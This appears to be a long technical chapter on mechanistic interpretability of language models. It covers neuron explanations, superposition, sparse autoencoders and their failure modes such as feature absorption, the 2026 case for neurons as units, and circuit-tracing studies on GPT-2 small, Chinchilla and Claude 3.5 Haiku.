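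The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meanings of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who used only one of these collections would have had a clear explanation of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

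The neuron was not unusual. Annotators studied lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list was top-ranked or random. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the random lists. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did, so a clear pattern is not good evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

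Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences in any direction within a region are often neighbors, so they tend to share a topic whether or not the direction represents that topic. The annotators also varied a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

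Some meanings held up across collections. In 23% to 30% of the word–neuron combinations tested within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of combinations, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

The main advice is to test explanations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tested its explanations of neurons that promote a particular next word on examples from at least two sources per neuron. It notes that a neuron could still behave differently on kinds of text missing from those examples. For a commercial model, the samples should therefore include code, several languages and long conversations as well as ordinary prose.

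It is also safer to test an explanation on a different dataset from the one used to form it. The test should include inputs that activate the part of the network being studied moderately or not at all, since the ten inputs that activate it most are all extreme cases. Annotators should see random examples mixed in, without knowing which ones are random. Anyone who reports the explanation should say which data it was tested on.

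Even a good sample can't rule out rare exceptions. If a part behaves as expected on 10,000 random inputs, researchers can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.03% of the source they sampled. In a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, 0.03% would be about 10 billion tokens. The estimate doesn't apply to other sources, including the prompts that customers will write after the model's release.

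## Finding the parts of a large network

Nanda and colleagues had a good idea of what to look for in the addition network. The sums wrap around at a fixed number, so the researchers rewrote the activations as combinations of waves and found that the network relied almost entirely on five frequencies.

Each layer of the language model Kimi K3 passes on 7,168 numbers per token, and a researcher can rewrite those numbers in infinitely many coordinate systems without losing information. For a small network trained on modular addition, the mathematics of the task suggests which coordinates to try, but no known theory of text does this for a language model.

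Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the wrong unit for studying a network, even though the network computes with neurons. Its reason was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For about the next three years, most researchers studying large models looked for parts other than neurons.

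### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes it as two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents each feature, or meaningful property of the input, as a direction in the space of its activations. The second is that it represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

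A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network has to keep track of three topics. It can give each topic an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

music = (1, 0), law = (−0.5, 0.87), cooking = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later part of the network checks for a topic by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that topic's arrow and adding the results. A text about music gives the activations (1, 0), so the check for music returns 1 and the other two return −0.5. If the network then sets negative values to zero, only the result for music remains, and two neurons have carried three features without error.

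The trick fails when several topics occur together. For a text about music and law, the arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks return half strength (0.5) for both music and law, and −1 for cooking. If all three topics are present, the arrows cancel out. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active at the same time, and most topics rarely occur together in ordinary text.

Looking at the neurons one by one would be confusing because each responds to more than one topic. The first neuron is positive for music and negative for the other two topics, while the second is positive for law, negative for cooking and unaffected by music. Each topic is easy to read along the right direction, but the researcher doesn't know the directions or how many there are. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than there are neurons.

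### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs, like the ones in Gemma Scope, try to learn these directions from the activations alone. An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes the model's activations x and calculates how active each feature in its list is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where the weights eᵢ and the threshold bᵢ are learned separately for each feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up one direction dᵢ per feature, plus a constant c:

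x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, with weight λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use every feature a little for every token, and no feature would need to have a specific meaning. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ by the same factor.

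In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero. The rule avoids a problem with the penalty, which pulls every activation toward zero, including those that should be large.

A trained SAE returns numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, and a person or a language model suggests what they have in common. For example, feature 31,164,353 in Anthropic's largest SAE is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues checked some of their labels by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the activating passages fit the label, and by turning the feature up or down to see whether the studied model's output changed as expected.

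Ratings like these can't reveal that a label is too broad, because they cover only passages that activate the feature. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score on an earlier automated test, even though the feature was inactive for most uses of the word.

### The 2024 runs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small models until May and June 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI applied them to models they were selling.

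| | Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest SAE | About 34 million | 16 million |
| Where in the model | Middle layer | Five-sixths of the way through |
| Features that were never active in 10 million tokens | About 65% | 7% |
| What the SAE missed | Up to 35% of the variance in the activations | With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power |

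The features in Claude 3 Sonnet were often abstract. Many responded to the same idea in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Some features were active both on code with security flaws and on general discussions of security flaws. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so a typical token could be described by a fairly short list of features.

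It is harder to judge how much the SAEs missed, because the answer depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On a commonly used scale, where 100% is the performance of the intact model and 0% is its performance with all activations at that layer set to zero, the SAE scored 98.2%. But setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had needed.

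Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that many people outside the field had missed the size of this gap. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model makes the easy improvements early in training and the last ones take the most computing power. Bushnaq estimated that inserting a single SAE usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power, and pointed out that studying how features interact means inserting SAEs at several layers at once. Nanda replied that this seemed true but that converting the loss into computing power is difficult to do well.

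In the addition network, replacing 433 neurons with fitted formulas left the loss almost unchanged. The GPT-4 result is much less accurate, and adding more features may not be enough to match that accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more features to reach the same error. Their error curves also fit better when they assumed a minimum error that would remain however many features they added. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise.

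### Dead, split and absorbed features

Dead features, which are never active, were the easiest problem to fix. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest SAE were alive. Up to 90% of the features in Gao and colleagues' SAEs were dead before they made two changes. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error.

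In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe how a single feature for mathematics in a small SAE may split into separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one. In one of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, they found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. Either version could be useful, but splitting makes the number of features depend on the size of the SAE as well as on the model.

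Chanin and colleagues also found a more serious problem, which they called absorption, in which one feature takes over part of another's role. They studied a feature in another Gemma Scope SAE that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and ablating that feature removed most of the model's evidence that the word begins with S.

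The penalty in the loss explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles. If an SAE activates both features at strength 1 for the word "short", the penalty is 2λ. It can instead learn a single feature for the sum of the two directions, which has length √2. Using that feature alone reconstructs the activations just as well, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ.

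To confirm this, the researchers trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation, so training an SAE more thoroughly won't get rid of it. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity only partly reduced it.

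This matters most when someone wants to use a feature as an alarm. A feature labeled "deception" might activate on nearly every example a researcher tries but fail to activate on a particular kind of deception, because a more specific feature has absorbed that case. A researcher couldn't detect the gap by reading the passages that activate the feature.

### Different features from the same model

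If an SAE finds the features a model actually uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder weights pointed in similar directions and their decoder weights did too.

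Two versions of an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The share was 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these one-off features had good labels, so a single SAE probably misses features that a person would find meaningful. The overlap increased with longer training but decreased with SAE size. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty shared more features with each other than SAEs that keep the k most active features.

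The addition networks also varied with their starting values, each using its own set of frequencies, but those were different networks. Paulo and Belrose got different descriptions of a single network. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new SAE. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The others had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare details of wording. Although these features differed from one SAE to the next, as a group they covered the same small regions of activation space each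 time. Researchers could therefore put more trust in a feature that reappears across several SAEs, but checking this takes several times as much training.

A good label doesn't show that the model has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study that showed a dead salmon photographs of people and found "significant" activity because of a statistical mistake. It is sensible to run the same SAE procedure on an untrained copy of the model, because an explanation that works equally well on both copies is not evidence of anything the model learned in training.

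### Weak results on practical tasks

An incomplete list of features might still be useful for detecting or changing a model's behavior. By 2025, researchers were comparing SAEs with simpler tools for these jobs, and the results were often disappointing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing two studies from that year, that supervised methods, which learn from labeled examples, often outperform SAEs. One of the two studies tested ways of steering a model, or changing its activations to change its output. Its title, as listed by Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features, includes "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

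Chanin and colleagues had seen something similar with first letters. They compared SAE features with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the same activations using words labeled with their first letters. No SAE did as well as the probes.

So a probe is probably the better choice for someone who already knows what to look for and has labeled examples of it. SAEs keep an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because they produce a list of candidates without labeled examples. Researchers are still making SAEs, and Neuronpedia's 2026 catalog includes some for recent open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 32B.

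### The return to neurons

During 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

Arora and colleagues found a flaw in the earlier comparisons. The feed-forward part of a layer computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them into the layer's output. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the numbers after the mixing, which have no special meaning individually. Individual neurons may be meaningful because the network applies its cut-off to each of them separately.

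Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar task. Given a beginning such as "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to prefer "does" to "do". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the others to their average activation. They needed about a hundredth as many parts when they used the neurons before the mixing step as when they used the numbers after it. With a better way of estimating the effects, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons reproduced its preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. SAE features did no better for a given number of parts. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave supporting results.

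These results show that a small number of neurons do this job, but not that each one has a clear meaning. The task also used only four simple sentence patterns. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a bolder argument about meaning. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in modern models can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counted these two directions, or poles, separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3,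 but leaves the details for a later paper.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The difference comes partly from better tools and newer models, and partly from a broader idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, but someone who watched it develop would see one job that had grown. Cammarata says the exact percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes, and advises against relying on it too heavily.

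Cammarata also revisited Inception v1, the source of the neuron for cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. In a version retrained at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the neurons were tangled because of poor architecture and weak tools, not superposition.

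### How well the neuron results hold up

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more strictly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the active experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied, then tested whether the description could predict the neuron's behavior. A second model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these estimates undid 73% of the damage caused by ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could restore. Random text is an easy comparison,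 so the replacement test is more impressive. The researchers found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates, but some are polysemantic.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) challenged the 92.2% figure, pointing out that the test had left out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This expert is always on, while the model chooses its other experts for each token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the model needed 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, instead of about 8%.

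The same study measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Within each family of non-mixture-of-experts models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
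| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A large model with clear neurons would therefore still be too large to explain like the addition network, which had 512 neurons for its entire task. Bushnaq's argument also suggests that a 2.9% rise in loss could correspond to a good deal of training in a strong model, so the weak activations may contain knowledge that matters for rare or difficult text.

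In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what a neuron contributes to the output when it is active. Most earlier studies had examined what makes a neuron active. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds the same list of numbers to the model's running total, multiplied by the strength of its activation. To read those lists as words, Shone and Dunlap used a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words.

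One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both cases, although the texts that activate it make it look polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

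A neuron could pass this test and still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, as long as it never combined the two. But for a researcher who wants to know what happened on a particular input, whether the neuron combines concepts in a single context is the more relevant question.

Neurons also worked reasonably well for practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

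All these results come from open-weight models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to closed models with unpublished architectures. The results also cover only the feed-forward parts of a model. Attention heads, which did some of the multiplying in the addition network, have no neurons of this kind.

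### What neurons would save

If neurons are good enough, researchers can skip the most expensive step in studying a large model, which is storing petabytes of activations and training SAEs with as many parameters as the model itself. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, since they are parts of the original model. And they are available at every checkpoint, whereas an SAE trained on the finished model may not fit earlier checkpoints.

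Someone would still have to find out what the neurons do. In a standard modern feed-forward layer, each neuron has three sets of weights, each as long as the list of numbers that the layer receives. If nearly all of Kimi K3's parameters belong to neurons of this type, it has about

2,800,000,000,000 ÷ (3 × 7,168) ≈ 130 million neurons.

Even at one cent per description, describing every neuron would cost about $1.3 million, or twice that with a separate description for each pole. A company that trains such models could afford this far more easily than a university could. The descriptions would also not explain how the neurons work together.

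Developers could instead train models whose parts are easier to find. OpenAI has trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. This approach doesn't explain existing commercial models, because it requires training new ones. Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary commercial architectures may be moving in a similar direction for other reasons, since a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token.

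Some of that apparent specialization may come from the router, the component that decides which experts receive a token, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It had not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

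## Tracing a computation in a large model and testing the explanation

Even with a list of a model's neurons or SAE features, researchers still have to find out which parts produce a behavior and how one part affects the next. This was fairly easy in the addition network, which has one layer and only does addition. A language model uses the same parts for many tasks, so researchers usually pick one narrow behavior and look for the parts that produce it.

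### Patching one part at a time

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. They made the sentences from 15 templates and subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

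The method needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail the behavior depends on. Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with a copy that had three unrelated names. The grammar stayed the same, but no name occurred twice and neither of the first two was the obvious answer.

Researchers then run the model on the original prompt but replace one part's activation with its value from the partner prompt, a step called patching. If the logit difference falls, that part was carrying information that differs between the two prompts. They repeat this for the other parts, then ablate all those that had little effect to see whether the behavior remains.

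The choice of paired sentence limits what patching can find. For example, both sentences in each of Wang and colleagues' pairs call for a name, so patching can't reveal how the model predicts that a name should come next.

### The cost of patching everything

Each patch takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the model on one prompt. To learn how the parts affect each other, a researcher also has to patch the connections between them. The table gives the number of connections from each part to parts in later layers or, for the addition network, from heads to neurons.

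| Model and parts | Passes to patch every part | Passes to patch every connection |
|---|---|---|
| Addition network, 4 heads and 512 neurons | 516 | 2,048 |
| GPT-2 small, heads | 144 | 9,504 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), heads | 5,120 | 12.9 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 459,000 | About 100 billion |
| Kimi K3, neurons (estimated) | 130 million | About 8 × 10¹⁵ |

These counts are for a single pair of prompts, and patching each token position separately multiplies them by the number of tokens in the prompt. If one run of Kimi K3 took a tenth of a second, patching every neuron would take about 150 days per pair. Researchers usually average results over at least a hundred pairs.

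Gradients avoid most of these runs. Suppose an activation has the value v on the original prompt and v′ on its partner, and m is the logit difference. Then

effect of the patch ≈ (v′ − v) × (slope of m with respect to v).

One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives this slope for every activation in the model. Two forward passes and one backward pass can therefore replace all 459,000 patches in Llama 3.1 8B.

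The estimate is wrong wherever the slope changes between v and v′. Suppose m = max(0, v − 1), so m is zero until v reaches 1 and then rises at the same rate as v. Patching v from 3 to 0 lowers m by 2. The slope at 3 is 1, so the formula predicts a fall of 3. The slope at 0 is 0, so using that slope instead would predict no effect. Attention can cause the same problem. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token hardly responds to small changes, but a large change might move its attention elsewhere.

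Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points, it predicts a fall of 2.1 in this example but needs ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues, who traced a grammar task to about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, got better results with RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats each nonlinear step, such as a neuron's cut-off, as multiplication by a fixed number, the factor that the step applied on that prompt. RelP also outperformed the other methods they compared on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of how well methods locate circuits.

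Arora and colleagues used the estimates only to choose neurons, then tested the choice by ablating parts of the original model. This test identifies neurons that were wrongly estimated to be important, but it may miss important neurons whose estimates were wrongly close to zero.

### GPT-2 small and the heads that took over

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so Wang and colleagues didn't need gradients. They worked backward from the output, using a form of patching that changes only the direct route from one head to a chosen target. Three heads in the later layers had a large positive effect on the output. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the right name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. Four earlier heads reduce their attention to the repeated name, and those four depend on still earlier heads that detect the repetition.

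The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues predicted that if the model relies on repetition, an extra sentence repeating Mary's name should confuse it. That sentence raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence repeating John's name lowered it to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

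They also proposed three tests that later studies have used in various forms.

Faithfulness is how well the circuit does the task on its own. To test it, Wang and colleagues set every head outside the circuit to its average activation on the three-name sentences. They didn't set these heads to zero because that could disturb later parts of the model that rely on the average. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

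A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. If a model has two separate mechanisms for the same task, either of which is enough, a circuit containing just one would be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the explanation. To detect this, researchers ablate the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample. Ablating random subsets or whole groups of heads revealed little difference between the circuit and the model. But when they searched for the worst subsets, they found some where the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

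The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Every head passed, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

Backup heads made completeness a problem. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little or nothing for this task started copying the name. The researchers suspect that this comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so it learns not to depend on any one of them.

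Anyone relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the three most important heads hardly matter. Backup heads also make the faithfulness test misleading. A simpler circuit without them came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues already knew that the simpler circuit left out some heads, but they could show that it was incomplete only by ablating parts of it.

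Another gap is that the study explains only attention heads. The feed-forward parts kept running throughout the tests, and the model couldn't do the task when the researchers ablated all the feed-forward parts after the first layer.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

A year later, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and is several hundred times larger. They studied how it answers multiple-choice exam questions. They needed a large model because smaller ones couldn't do the task. When the models had to name the right letter, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, while the largest scored 68%.

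They studied only how the model turns the right answer into a letter, and left aside how it works out the answer. Instead of patching thousands of parts, they measured the direct effect of every part in one forward pass. This is possible because a transformer's logits are, apart from a final rescaling, a sum of contributions from all its heads and feed-forward layers. 45 parts (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect, and patching them all together recovered most of the model's accuracy on the chosen topics.

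A part's direct effect leaves out any influence it has through other parts. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 parts one at a time, one head in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than direct effect, because it passes information about the correct answer to later heads. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this and suspected that backup behavior was distorting some of their results.

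So the methods for finding parts worked at this size, but explaining what the parts compute was harder. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the information that guides this attention into three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions represented something like "the second item in a list". If so, the compressed version should also work for other labels. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to use both general information about position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D.

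The explanation of the addition network did not need a test like this, because it covered every possible input.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on tracing computations through features instead of whole heads and layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company was selling at the time.

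The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder uses a small number of active features to predict a feed-forward part's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it is given. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

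Replacing the feed-forward parts with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is easier to read than the original but less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer research model, using text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same token as the original half the time. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

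To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. At each layer and token, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as an "error node" that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization, copying their values from the original model and treating them as constants. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

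With freezing, the effect of one feature on another is simply the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the input to any feature is the sum of these effects. Researchers draw an attribution graph with the features as nodes and the effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less influential ones. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes at the default setting. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

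Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas features to Texas features to Austin, and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer path in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, although it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes.

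### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough, informal estimate by the people who built the tool. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some of the failures occur because the method freezes attention, taking it as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features for text following the letter B, but did not show how the model picked 1945, because that choice happens in the attention. Lieberum and colleagues had already studied this kind of behavior in Chinchilla by looking at attention heads, so the newer method was in one respect a step back on multiple-choice questions.

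Error nodes cause other failures. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

The graphs are also less reliable across more layers. When the researchers changed a feature in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the influence in the graph and the measured effect of an ablation had a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing experiments, and the support for the explanation comes from running those experiments on the original model.

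Lindsey and colleagues say that the overall picture for a prompt is usually clear within one to two hours, before further checks. Anthropic estimated that tracing the computation takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. At one to two hours each, one person working full time would need 6 to 13 years to work through as many prompts as the addition network has inputs.

### What has improved since

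Researchers outside Anthropic can now use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library for popular open-weight models, with graphs that anyone can explore on Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers another library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that takes images as well as text, although human experts still work out the final circuit from the graph.

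The biggest gap in this tracing method was that it didn't explain why an attention head attends to a particular token. In July 2025, Anthropic partly filled this gap by adding an explanation based on how features interact. The company called the addition a significant improvement that allowed previously impossible analyses, but it listed many open questions.

Size still limits tracing in practice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces effects from only the 7,500 most influential features on a prompt, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

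Starting with neurons may take fewer resources. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example on Llama 3.1 8B using ordinary neurons and found small groups that represent steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing these neurons changed the model's answer. As with attribution graphs, the method freezes attention while estimating effects.

Feature labels turned out to be less reliable than they seemed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features in one model that both seemed to mean "green". When the model was asked for the color of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer from green to red, but suppressing the other didn't change the answer. The second feature mattered for writing green as a color code on web pages.

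The team collected ten such groups of look-alike features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. With only the text that activates each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding information about which later features and output words each feature promotes improved the score to 0.355. The sample is small, but the result suggests that researchers shouldn't infer a feature's role in a computation from its label.

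### How the scores compare with the addition network

The 87% from GPT-2 small and the 95% of variance that the five-wave rule explained in the addition network measure different things. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons with formulas, so their test would have failed if they had misunderstood what the neurons compute. Wang and colleagues kept the circuit's original heads running and ablated the others, so the circuit would have scored 87% even if every description of a head had been wrong. They had to check the descriptions separately, for example by measuring how often a head copies the name it attends to.

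| | What the researchers tested | Result | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, addition network | Formulas in place of 433 neurons | Loss almost unchanged | All 12,769 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 26 heads, with other heads ablated | 87% of the logit difference | A sample from 15 templates |
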